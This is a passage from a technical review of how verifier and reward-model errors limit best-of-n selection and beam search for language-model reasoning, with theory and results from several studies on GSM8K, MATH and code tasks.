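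Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose limit is below 100%, and any pool size at which testing stops, two other verifiers exist that perform almost identically up to that size. As the pool grows further, the accuracy of one approaches 0% and that of the other approaches 100%. The proof changes only the part of the curve nearest the origin. If the change affects a share δ of the wrong candidates, accuracy at pool size n moves by at most (1 − π)nδ. With π = 0.2, the difference stays within one percentage point for every pool of up to 100 candidates if δ is at most one in 8,000. Ranking these wrong candidates above every correct one makes the limit 0%, and ranking them below the best correct ones makes it 100%.

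The zero limit can matter in practice. Here 80% of samples are wrong, so an error that affects one wrong candidate in 8,000 occurs in one sample in 10,000. A pool of 10,000 samples would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such error.

Knowing that the curve is concave would make the accuracy measured on a small pool a lower bound for larger pools, because accuracy could then only rise or level off. It wouldn't give a useful upper bound, because a verifier with a concave curve can match the early results and go on to approach 100%.

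The n-fold limit on errors also explains why results from small pools look reassuring. Iyengar proves a version for pass-or-fail verifiers: if 0.1% of wrong answers pass, they lower accuracy in a pool of ten by at most one percentage point.

To test their theory, Dorner and colleagues used general Qwen3 and Llama models, not specially trained verifiers, both to write solutions and to score them. The verifier reasoned through each solution and scored it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They took the first few GSM8K test questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly, then sampled and scored 1,000 solutions to each. They used these to estimate each verifier's ROC curve and simulated best-of-n by drawing from the 1,000 solutions.

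On one of these questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, the verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy in pools of up to three solutions, but their accuracies diverged in larger pools. On another question, with solutions by Llama-3.2-3B, the theory's predictions were within one percentage point of the simulated accuracies. Both the ROC curves and the simulated pools came from the same 1,000 solutions. The agreement therefore confirms the formulas, but a developer who wants to forecast accuracy wouldn't have the ROC curve yet.

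The researchers also ran the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. On GSM8K the two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small sample counts but clearly different accuracy at larger ones. Testing only small pools might have made the 4-billion-parameter model seem just as good. On both datasets rejection sampling, which the researchers stopped after 25 attempts, did better than best-of-n at first, but best-of-n caught up as the number of samples increased. These pools are far smaller than 3,200 samples. Even the single-question experiments, with 1,000 solutions each, don't measure errors that appear once in 10,000 samples.

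More elaborate forecasting doesn't solve this problem. Iyengar's method uses a small labelled pilot to estimate the distribution of scores and predict accuracy at much larger budgets. It predicted accuracy better than a fitted power law in several settings, including software-engineering agents, but not when the system returned the top-scoring candidate. The method was much better at comparing ways to use a given budget, coming within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. That task is easier because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change which one is best.

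### Random errors and systematic errors

Random mistakes and systematic ones affect the slope very differently. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured the effect of random mistakes by reversing a chosen share of the verifier's verdicts at random. The verifier was a program that compared the final answer with the answer key. The candidates were 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions, written by a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that was right 20.9% of the time on a single try.

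If a share ε of verdicts is reversed, a correct candidate passes with probability 1 − ε and a wrong one with probability ε, so the slope is (1 − ε)/ε.

| Verdicts reversed | Slope at the origin | Accuracy of best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| none | no wrong candidate passes | 77.2% |
| 10% | 9 | 53.1% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 28.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 21.1% |

The 77.2% is the coverage of the pools. Reversing one verdict in ten removed 43% of the possible gain from selection over a single sample, and reversing three in ten removed 86%. For comparison, majority voting reached 45.5%.

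For a problem with π = 0.2, the limit formula gives 69% with a slope of 9 and 37% with a slope of 2.3. Hou's results are lower because they average over questions of very different difficulty, including the 23% for which none of the 32 candidates was correct. Larger pools would not have helped much. With 10% of verdicts reversed, even a question with no correct candidates has a 97% chance of at least one pass among 32. Once a pass is almost certain, more samples add correct and wrong passes in the same proportion, so accuracy barely changes.

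Systematic errors at the top can cause a decline even at a much lower error rate. Suppose the generator solves a problem 30% of the time and a program reverses 0.1% of verdicts at random. The slope is then 999, and accuracy levels off at 99.8%. In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 0.1% of solutions were all wrong, the slope is zero and accuracy falls to 4.1% at 3,200 samples.

Hou also tried a verifier that checked only whether the response had the required format. Best-of-32 with this verifier scored 21.3%, hardly better than a single sample. The verifier checked the format reliably, but correct and wrong solutions passed at nearly the same rate, so its slope was close to 1.

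Noisy verdicts did far less damage in training than in selection. When Hou used the verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed as the reward for reinforcement learning, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact verdicts produced, while selection kept 57%. Hou attributes the difference to training averaging over many verdicts, while selection depends on one candidate. A verifier that works well as a training reward may therefore not work well for best-of-n.

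Hou points out that learned verifiers may behave differently from a program with random faults because their errors are correlated. A learned verifier tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same misleading feature appears. If candidates with that feature also get very high scores, accuracy declines instead of leveling off. Hou's experiment therefore probably overestimates how well a learned verifier with the same error rate would perform.

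### How many labelled samples it takes

A developer who plans to use pools of 3,200 needs to know how often the verifier is right in roughly the top 1/3,200 of its scores, because 63% of the winners would come from that range. A random test set would need about 32,000 labelled samples to include ten from that range. If eight of those ten were correct, a 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct samples would still run from 44% to 97%.

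The training set of Cobbe and colleagues has roughly 750,000 solutions, of which only around 234 would be in the top 1/3,200. It has 100 solutions per problem, so about 97% of the problems would have no solution in the top 1/3,200 for that problem.

Counting problem by problem matters because the limit applies to each problem separately. Combining scores from many problems can make a verifier look better at identifying correct solutions than it is, because the combined measure also rewards recognising easy problems. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar found an area under the curve of 0.79 with all tasks combined but 0.75 within tasks. Only the within-task figure is relevant to best-of-n, which never compares candidates for different problems.

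The developer can score all 32,000 samples and label only the ten with the highest scores, which saves a lot of work when the labels come from mathematicians reading proofs. The generator must still write all 32,000 samples, and the verifier must still score them, for each problem the developer examines this way.

Most published measures mainly reflect more ordinary scores. Verifier C's worst errors would barely affect its average accuracy or area under the curve, since only about two samples in 1,000 get its highest score. Dorner and colleagues mention the partial area under the curve, an older measure that counts only a chosen range of F. It can be limited to the relevant corner of the curve, but it needs just as many samples there. *Whether or Where?* (2026) measures the top more directly, by taking the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of 32 responses and subtracting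 the share among all 32. Those four are the top eighth of the scores. Verifier C would do well on this measure, with a difference of about 20 percentage points.

Best-of-4 benchmarks have the same limitation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts on subjects including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. This is harder than the usual choice between two responses, and the scores do predict results in somewhat larger pools. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average performance when picking from 16 candidates.

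That is good evidence about pools of 16, but accuracy in pools of thousands depends on errors that the benchmark would rarely include. With three randomly chosen wrong responses per prompt, verifier C's worst errors would appear in only 0.6% of prompts. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84.1%, so a change of 0.6 percentage points would be easy to miss. On prompts with three randomly chosen wrong responses, verifiers A, C and B would score about 53%, 48% and 44%. They rank in the same order in pools of 16, but in pools of 3,200 verifier B is right three times as often as C.

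## What happened when verifiers ranked hundreds or thousands of samples

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on 100 solutions per problem, then had it rank pools of up to 3,200. Accuracy rose until the pools reached 400 solutions and then fell. The same 6-billion-parameter model generated the training and test solutions at the same temperature, so generator shift can't have caused the drop.

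Random mistakes would have made accuracy level off, as they did for Hou, so on some problems the errors must have been concentrated among the highest scores. With 3,200 solutions, Cobbe and colleagues got their best results by taking a vote among about the top 30, which suggests that correct answers were still common just below the top-ranked solution.

### What the first decline leaves open

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to "adversarial" solutions, but they don't show any or describe the errors in the solutions that ranked first in the largest pools. Their appendix prints some top-ranked solutions from pools of 100, chosen partly for variety. One adds up the weight of a student's five books but leaves out two. Another treats 500 dollars as the price of one book, when it is the price of 100. In a third, two people divide 100 dollars so that one gets four times as much as the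 other, and the solution gives the larger share as 400 dollars.

Every calculation in these solutions is correct because the generator had a calculator. The mistakes are misreadings of the question, as in the toy problem described earlier. If solutions with misreadings also ranked first in the pools of 3,200, the verifier failed on ordinary errors, and "adversarial" is a misleading name for them. But the appendix doesn't show whether those pools of 100 contained a correct solution, and if they didn't, any top-ranked solution would have been wrong.

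Chance could explain a small decline. The test set has about 1,000 problems, so a drop of one percentage point is a net loss of about ten problems. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because a larger pool gives the verifier more well-reasoned solutions to choose from, and a faulty key marks them wrong. But only about 1.7% of the problems are faulty or ambiguous, so this effect can't exceed about 1.7 points.

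The generator's mistakes may also have differed between the training and test problems. It had trained on the training problems and their reference solutions for two epochs before it wrote the solutions that the verifier learned from, but it had never seen the test problems. Cobbe and colleagues did not test this possibility, or whether more training solutions per problem would move the peak beyond 400. One of their verifiers trained on 300 solutions per problem, but it also ranked only 300 at test time.

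### A process verifier that kept gaining up to 1,860 samples

Two years later, Lightman and colleagues found, by contrast, that their process verifier selected correct answers more often as the pools grew. They fine-tuned their generator and verifiers from the base GPT-4 model and drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. With the full pool, the process verifier chose a correct answer on 78.2% of the problems. It beat an outcome verifier and majority voting at every pool size, by a margin that widened with the pool. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting.

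The 78.2% figure is based on one pool per problem, and with 500 problems its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Lightman and colleagues tried four ways of combining step scores into a score for the whole solution. The results ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, so the choice made little difference.

Lightman and colleagues also divided the problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest fifth, the outcome verifier's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, while the process verifier's did not. This decline matches the earlier worked example, in which accuracy peaked once nearly every pool contained a correct solution. Both verifiers gained most on the hardest fifth, where a correct solution may not appear until the pool is large. Average accuracy over all problems can therefore rise while accuracy on the easy ones falls.

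The process verifier's advantage also held on 234 questions from recent exams, which the models could not have seen in training. It chose a correct answer from pools of 100 samples on 72.9% of them, against 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting. The outcome verifier did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics questions, and better only on the competition mathematics questions (49.1% against 32.8%).

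It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from labelling individual steps, because the verifiers were trained on different solutions. The outcome verifier was trained on 100 random solutions per problem. The process verifier's training set was about a tenth as large and consisted mostly of wrong solutions that earlier versions of the verifier had scored highly, a kind that is rare in random samples.

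To separate the effect of step labels from that of the specially chosen solutions, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller verifiers on identical solutions, with labels from the large process verifier instead of people. When choosing from 500 samples, verifiers trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than those trained on outcome labels, at every training set size up to 200 solutions per problem. Step labels therefore helped on their own, but this experiment doesn't show whether they prevent a decline in pools of thousands.

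The large process verifier still gave high scores to some wrong solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counts 30 possible exchanges but only five that restore the bags. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the color Alice gave him and he can return either one. The solution therefore gives 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the verifier accepted it. The generator solved this problem on 18.5% of its tries.

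### Newer reward models and pools of up to 8,192

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, from October 2026, uses the largest pools so far. The responses come from the 10,000 per problem that Brown and colleagues collected in 2024 from models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-12B, on mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The reward models are from 2025 and had not been trained specifically on these generators' outputs. To estimate accuracy at each pool size, the researchers drew 1,000 random pools from the 10,000 responses.

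| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 512 | n = 2,048 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 37.3% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| Model by Malik and colleagues, 8 billion | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was still improving at the largest pool sizes, though more slowly than at first. The model by Malik and colleagues had nearly plateaued, gaining only 0.3 points as the pool grew from 2,048 to 8,192 samples.

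These averages hide large declines on some problems. In the cases the paper separates out because a larger pool led to worse choices, the best Skywork model's accuracy fell from 16.2% with 256 samples to 4.9% with 8,192. These cases were chosen because accuracy fell, so a steep fall is expected, and 4.9% is a poor guide to accuracy on a typical problem. Pools of 8,192 drawn from 10,000 responses also usually include some of the same few top-scoring responses, so the result for any one problem depends on those few.

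The paper estimates where a decline should begin if scores follow normal distributions. The highest of n scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Setting this equal for correct responses (c) and wrong ones (w) gives the pool size at which the best wrong response catches up:

$$n^{\star}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The formula applies when correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones have more spread-out scores. This was true of about 71% of the problems examined, yet average accuracy kept rising. One likely reason is that $n^{\star}$ varies enormously. Applied to the average scores that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model gave answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the formula gives about 125 samples for the grade-school problems in GSM8K and about 25,000 for the competition problems in MATH. The second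 number is very rough, because rounding in the published averages could change it several-fold. The actual scores are also not quite normally distributed. Still, accuracy with the same reward model could plausibly start to decline at very different pool sizes on easy and hard problems.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found declines in much smaller pools. Their generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and their main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project, which trains on general human preferences. They tested pools of up to 512:

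| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Two small Skywork models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, also rose and then fell on GSM8K.

Poor reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the large fall on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Many of its questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, so guessing would score far more than 1.7%. The reward model may have given its highest scores to responses that never stated an answer in a form the grader could read. Those responses would still be useless to a developer who needs a readable answer, but selecting them is a different error from selecting a convincing wrong solution.

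Yu, Wu and Block, unlike Cobbe and colleagues, examined a wrong response that a reward model ranked first in a large pool, in this case out of 1,000. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's amount and David's, which is 100 pounds. The response correctly works out that David does 100 pounds, but then takes half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's. This gives Raymond 50 pounds instead of 200, and a difference of 50. The response also ignores the required answer format. Yu, Wu and Block attribute the ranking to the reward model's preference for long, detailed explanations. One example can't establish that, but the error is another ordinary slip in an otherwise orderly solution.

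Few published curves go beyond 128 samples with current reasoning models as generators. Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 256 samples' worth of compute, but that model is from early 2025, and the other experiments with large pools used generators from 2024 or earlier. Current models solve far more of these problems on the first try, so a large pool has less room to improve accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time and a wrong solution is twice as likely as a correct one to get a top score, the limit formula gives 82% accuracy for a very large pool, which is worse than a single sample. It is still unknown whether verifiers make such errors on current models' solutions, and this can't be determined from the older curves.

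### Search that uses the verifier at every step

Beam search uses the verifier while solutions are being written, whereas best-of-n uses it only after they are all finished. The generator writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best. The generator then writes several continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This saves computation if the verifier scores steps accurately, but the program discards a correct line of reasoning if the verifier scores it too low in any round.

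In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on 500 MATH problems with a PaLM 2 generator. They trained a process verifier for this generator, using automatic step labels from the generator's completions. The largest budget was 256 solutions, or 256 beams for beam search.

Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. On the easier problems, beam search got worse with more computation, but best-of-n did not. On moderately hard problems, beam search was consistently better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems.

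Snell and colleagues also tried letting the generator write a few more steps before the verifier judged a partial solution. Looking ahead should make the judgements more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods given the same amount of computation. This is partly because looking three steps ahead counts as four times the computation. Snell and colleagues also think the search exploited the verifier's errors. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps.

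They used weighted best-of-n, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. This makes it less vulnerable to a single high-scoring error. Suppose a wrong answer appears once with a score of 0.99 and the correct answer appears three times with a score of 0.4 each time. Ordinary best-of-n returns the wrong answer, while the weighted version returns the correct one, with a total of 1.2. The absence of a decline up to 256 samples therefore does not show that the top-ranked solution was reliable.

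Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether beam search discards correct reasoning. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and trained two kinds of verifier from each. One, an outcome value model, estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. They trained it on 50 of the generator's solutions per GSM8K problem or 100 per MATH problem. They trained the other, a process verifier, on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with automatically generated step labels.

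They compared the coverage of the solutions that the search completed with the coverage of the same number of complete solutions drawn by ordinary sampling. The table gives the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath at each MATH difficulty level. A positive number means that beam search had higher coverage.

| Guide for the search | Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
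|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process verifier | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process verifier | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The verifiers helped at every difficulty level with one complete solution but hurt at every level with 32, mostly by more on harder problems. Across all of MATH, ordinary sampling overtook the search guided by the outcome value model at only four solutions.

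To find out why, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches that kept eight of 64 partial solutions at each step. They called a partial solution valid if the generator could complete it correctly at least once in four tries for GSM8K or 16 for MATH. They classified each failed search by whether the generator had failed to produce a valid partial solution or the verifier had discarded every valid one.

| Problems | Generator | No valid partial solution written | All valid ones discarded |
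|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeekMath | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeekMath | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH | Mistral | 22.9% | 77.1% |

The percentages are estimates, because a few tries can miss a valid partial solution. One that leads to the right answer 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 tries. A flawed partial solution can also reach the right answer by luck. Even so, the verifier seems to have caused most of the failures. It most often discarded every valid partial solution when fewer than a quarter of the candidates were valid.

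Yu, Li and Wang gave the verifiers up to 256 possible first steps and measured how often they kept at least one valid step. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a valid step among them, but the verifiers' success rate rose only slightly, leveled off or fell, even when they could keep 16 steps.

Snell and colleagues found that beam search did the most harm on easy problems. These results seem to conflict with that finding, largely because the two groups measured different things. Snell and colleagues counted correct final choices, while coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 solutions is correct, even if a verifier would not have chosen it. The losses in the table therefore matter most when an exact check, such as a proof checker, makes the final choice.

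### What separates the gains from the declines

The best-of-n experiments fall roughly into three groups:

| Result | Experiment | Verifier's training | Largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued gain | Lightman and colleagues, process verifier | Human step labels on the generator's own solutions, mostly high-scoring errors | 1,860 |
| Continued gain on average | *Tail Competition*, 8-billion-parameter Skywork | General preferences | 8,192 |
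| Near plateau | *Tail Competition*, model by Malik and colleagues | General preferences | 8,192 |
| No decline on easy problems, little gain on the hardest | Snell and colleagues, weighted best-of-n | Automatic step labels from the generator's own completions | 256 |
| Decline after 400 | Cobbe and colleagues | Final-answer labels on the generator's own solutions | 3,200 |
| Decline by 512 | Yu, Wu and Block | General preferences | 512 |

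Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline even though they trained their verifier on the generator's own outputs, while the Skywork models improved on average without such training. It can still matter a great deal. Snell and colleagues trained a verifier on their own generator's outputs only after finding that one trained on GPT-4's solutions was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n.

Larger verifiers may be more robust, but the evidence is weak. Among the three Skywork models in *Tail Competition*, the largest gained the most, 6.0 percentage points between 32 and 8,192 samples. The smallest gained 4.7 and the middle one 4.4, so the gains did not rise steadily with size. The model by Malik and colleagues also has 8 billion parameters but gained only 2.8. The smaller Skywork models that declined on GSM8K ranked a different generator's answers to easier problems, so size alone may not explain their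 decline. Cobbe and colleagues published a curve beyond 100 samples only for their 6-billion-parameter verifier, not for the 175-billion-parameter one.

The evidence for step labels is better, because Lightman and colleagues compared them with outcome labels on the same solutions. But label quality also seems to matter. Yu, Li and Wang found that the process verifier did worse than the outcome value model on MATH, and they suspect the cause was noise and missing labels in Math-Shepherd. Only Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps. Automatic labels can reward a faulty step if the solution still reaches the correct answer.

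Problem difficulty affects how accuracy changes as the pool grows, even when the verifier stays the same. A developer who tests mostly hard problems may see accuracy rise and miss a decline on easy ones.

Beam search can select much more strongly for high verifier scores than best-of-n does with the same budget. Best-of-256 can make a solution at most 256 times as common among the winners as among ordinary samples. Beam search that keeps a quarter of its candidates at each step can make a partial solution about four times as common per step, or about a million times ($4^{10}$) as common over ten steps. A beam search with a budget of 256 can therefore reach errors that best-of-n would rarely encounter in pools of many thousands, which may be why Snell and colleagues saw beam search's performance decline on easy problems when best-of-n's did not.

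## Finding the correct answer when it is rare in the pool

Large pools are most useful on problems the generator rarely solves. If a correct answer appears once in 1,000 samples, a pool of 100 probably won't contain one, while a pool of 3,200 will contain about three on average. But the verifier has to rank one of those three above nearly 3,200 wrong candidates.

### How selective the highest scores must be

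Picking the top-scored candidate from a very large pool multiplies the generator's odds of being correct by the slope of the verifier's ROC curve at the origin. This slope is how many times as likely a correct candidate is as a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. Here one candidate in 1,000 is correct, so the generator's odds are 1 to 999. The slope must be 999 for an even chance of returning a correct answer and 8,991 for 90% accuracy. A slope of 20 gives only 2% accuracy here, though it gave 83% on a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time.

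Some verifiers could reach a factor of 999, but only in very large pools. Suppose the scores of wrong candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of correct candidates have mean 2 and the same spread. This verifier scores the correct candidate above the wrong one in 92% of pairs, and a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. Yet best-of-n would return a correct answer only about 11% of the time with 1,000 samples and 19% with 3,200. Rejection sampling could reach 50%, but only with a threshold so high that it would need about 34,000 samples on average.

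Accuracy would eventually approach 100% as the pool grows, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* explains why this takes so long. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with pool size under an exact check, but at best roughly as a power of pool size when scores are normally distributed.

### Few training examples of rare successes

Suppose a training set includes 1,000 problems of this difficulty, with 100 samples each. Only about 95 of the problems (9.5%) would have at least one correct sample. For the other 905, every sample would be wrong, and a verifier could fit them all by learning that problems of this kind usually go unsolved and giving every solution a low score. That lowers the training loss but doesn't help the verifier rank solutions to the same problem.

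Hosseini and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, which removes this shortcut but can't use the 905 problems. Getting a correct example for 95% of the problems would take about 3,000 samples per problem, 30 times as many.

A verifier might still recognise a rare correct solution because it resembles correct solutions to easier problems. The GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues read give some support for this. Excluding one problem with a wrong answer key, the reasoning was sound in 11 of the 12 correct solutions to problems that the generator solved in at most 10% of its samples. This is a small sample of grade-school problems, but it suggests that most rare correct answers are not lucky guesses.

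### An average can hide opposite trends

Suppose half the problems in a test set are like the earlier worked example, where the generator is right 30% of the time and 0.1% of samples are high-scoring errors. On the other half, the generator is right once in 1,000 samples, and the verifier always ranks a correct solution first.

| Pool size | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
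| 16 | 98.1% | 1.6% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 50.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 33.0% | 50.0% |
| 3,200 | 4.1% | 95.9% | 50.0% |

The two trends cancel because both depend on whether the pool contains a one-in-a-thousand sample, which is an error on the easy problems and the correct answer on the hard ones. Drawing 16 samples for each easy problem and 3,200 for each hard one would give 97% accuracy, but a developer who saw only the average would conclude that drawing more than 16 makes no difference.

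Real problems won't cancel so neatly, but the outcome verifier of Lightman and colleagues showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

### Coverage rose to 98% while selection barely improved

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an answer from up to 10,000 samples by Llama-3-8B-Instruct: majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The reward model, ArmoRM, ranked highly on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark. The test used 128 problems from MATH.

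Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate in the pool, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. About 20 more of the 128 problems had a correct candidate, but the method solved only about one more. With 10,000 samples, 126 problems had a correct candidate, and the method returned one for only 53 of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between coverage and accuracy the generation-verification gap, which widened here from 42 to 57 percentage points.

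Majority voting levels off because rare correct answers never win the vote. The reward model's plateau is harder to interpret because accuracy may have stopped changing on every problem, or gains on some problems may have offset losses on others. The newer reward models in *Tail Competition* produced both gains and losses on the same set of responses, so offsetting changes are plausible.

### Results for pools where correct answers are a minority

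Two studies from 2026 report accuracy separately for problems where correct answers are scarce. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) tested a verifier on 441 hard geometry problems, with a pool of 16 sampled solutions for each. The generator and the verifier were both fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the verifier was trained on 31,701 solutions labeled right or wrong. The pool contained a correct solution for 68.9% of the problems, but the verifier's top-ranked solution (best-of-16) was correct for only 36.5%.

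In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) used pools of 32 candidates from a 600-million-parameter Qwen model. The verifier is a model trained to reconstruct a solution's reasoning from the question and the final answer. It gives a candidate a high score if the candidate's reasoning is probable given its answer. Korman tested it on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

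The table compares the verifier's accuracy with that of a random pick from the same pools. The last column shows how much the verifier multiplied the odds of a correct choice.

| Problems | Random pick | Verifier's pick | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, one correct candidate of 16 | 6.3% | 14.6% | 2.6 |
| Geometry, two correct | 12.5% | 26.6% | 2.5 |
| Geometry, three or more correct | 45.7% | 66.8% | 2.4 |
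| GSM8K, correct answers a minority | 21.7% | 38.3% | 2.2 |
| GSM8K, correct answers a majority | 84.8% | 92.7% | 2.3 |
| Countdown, correct answers a minority | 19.6% | 92.9% | 54 |
| Countdown, correct answers a majority | 81.6% | 99.5% | 45 |

On each task, the verifier improves the odds by about the same factor whether correct answers are scarce or common. The geometry verifier therefore doesn't seem to judge candidates much worse when correct ones are rare. It improves the odds about 2.5-fold in every group, which is enough to do well when nearly half the candidates are correct but not when only one is. These factors are rough because they come from group averages. For pools with one correct candidate, Yue and Qu's confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 3.7.

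Countdown is an unusually easy task for a verifier. The answer is a complete expression that a few lines of code could check exactly, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number that shows little of how the model reached it.

Neither study included problems with a success rate near one in 1,000. In Korman's minority groups, about a fifth of the candidates were correct. If the factors stayed the same in very large pools, a factor of 54 would give about 5% accuracy on a one-in-1,000 problem, and a factor of 2.5 would give 0.25%. The factors might change, because the selected candidates have higher scores in larger pools, and the verifier could be more or less reliable at those scores. Korman's training method also leaves out problems for which all 32 samples are wrong, which would exclude about 97% of one-in-1,000 problems.

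Both studies also show how much an average can hide. On GSM8K, Korman's verifier was right on 76.5% of the problems whose pools held both correct and wrong answers, compared with 75.4% for majority voting. But it was far better than voting where correct answers were a minority (38.3% versus 19.3%) and worse where they were a majority (92.7% versus 99.7%). In the geometry study, weighting votes by the verifier's scores gave 37.9% accuracy with eight samples per problem and 38.0% with 16, although coverage rose from 60.3% to 68.9%.

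The weighted vote did better than best-of-16 when at least three candidates were correct. When only one was correct, the vote's accuracy was 4.9%, compared with 14.8% for best-of-16. A vote tends to override a lone answer, whether that answer is correct or a high-scoring error.

### Answers that take many attempts are more often wrong

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a related problem in programming. It used the unit tests supplied with HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, as the verifier instead of a learned model. The researchers drew 200 programs per task, accepted the first one that passed, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether it worked. The rate of false passes rose as they allowed more attempts.

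Passes that came after many attempts were more likely to be false, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before it. The tasks were mostly either easy or very hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so the tasks that needed many attempts were the hard ones, where false passes were more likely.

A program that passes the tests can be less likely to be correct on a hard task even if the tests are just as good there. Suppose that on every task, 1% of samples are wrong programs that pass. If the model writes a correct program half the time, a passing program is correct 98% of the time, and the model needs about two attempts on average to get one that passes. If it writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, a passing program is correct only 9% of the time, and the model needs about 91 attempts on average to get one that passes.

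That reasoning also applies to a learned verifier, but the measured rates do not. The unit tests in this study never rejected a correct program, and their errors came from cases they did not cover. A few tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect. False passes also increased sharply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

The researchers also calculated the best limit on sampling attempts if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. For all four Llama and Code Llama models in that comparison, the limit was five or fewer. This assumes that the system can return nothing, without penalty, when no program passes. Best-of-n always returns something, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly.

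Tests written by a language model can also fail to identify a correct program. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), even the best possible use of such tests left accuracy 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points below coverage in four comparisons. Correct and wrong programs often produced the same test results, so no selection rule based on those results could have distinguished them.

### A prompted verifier that did better in larger pools

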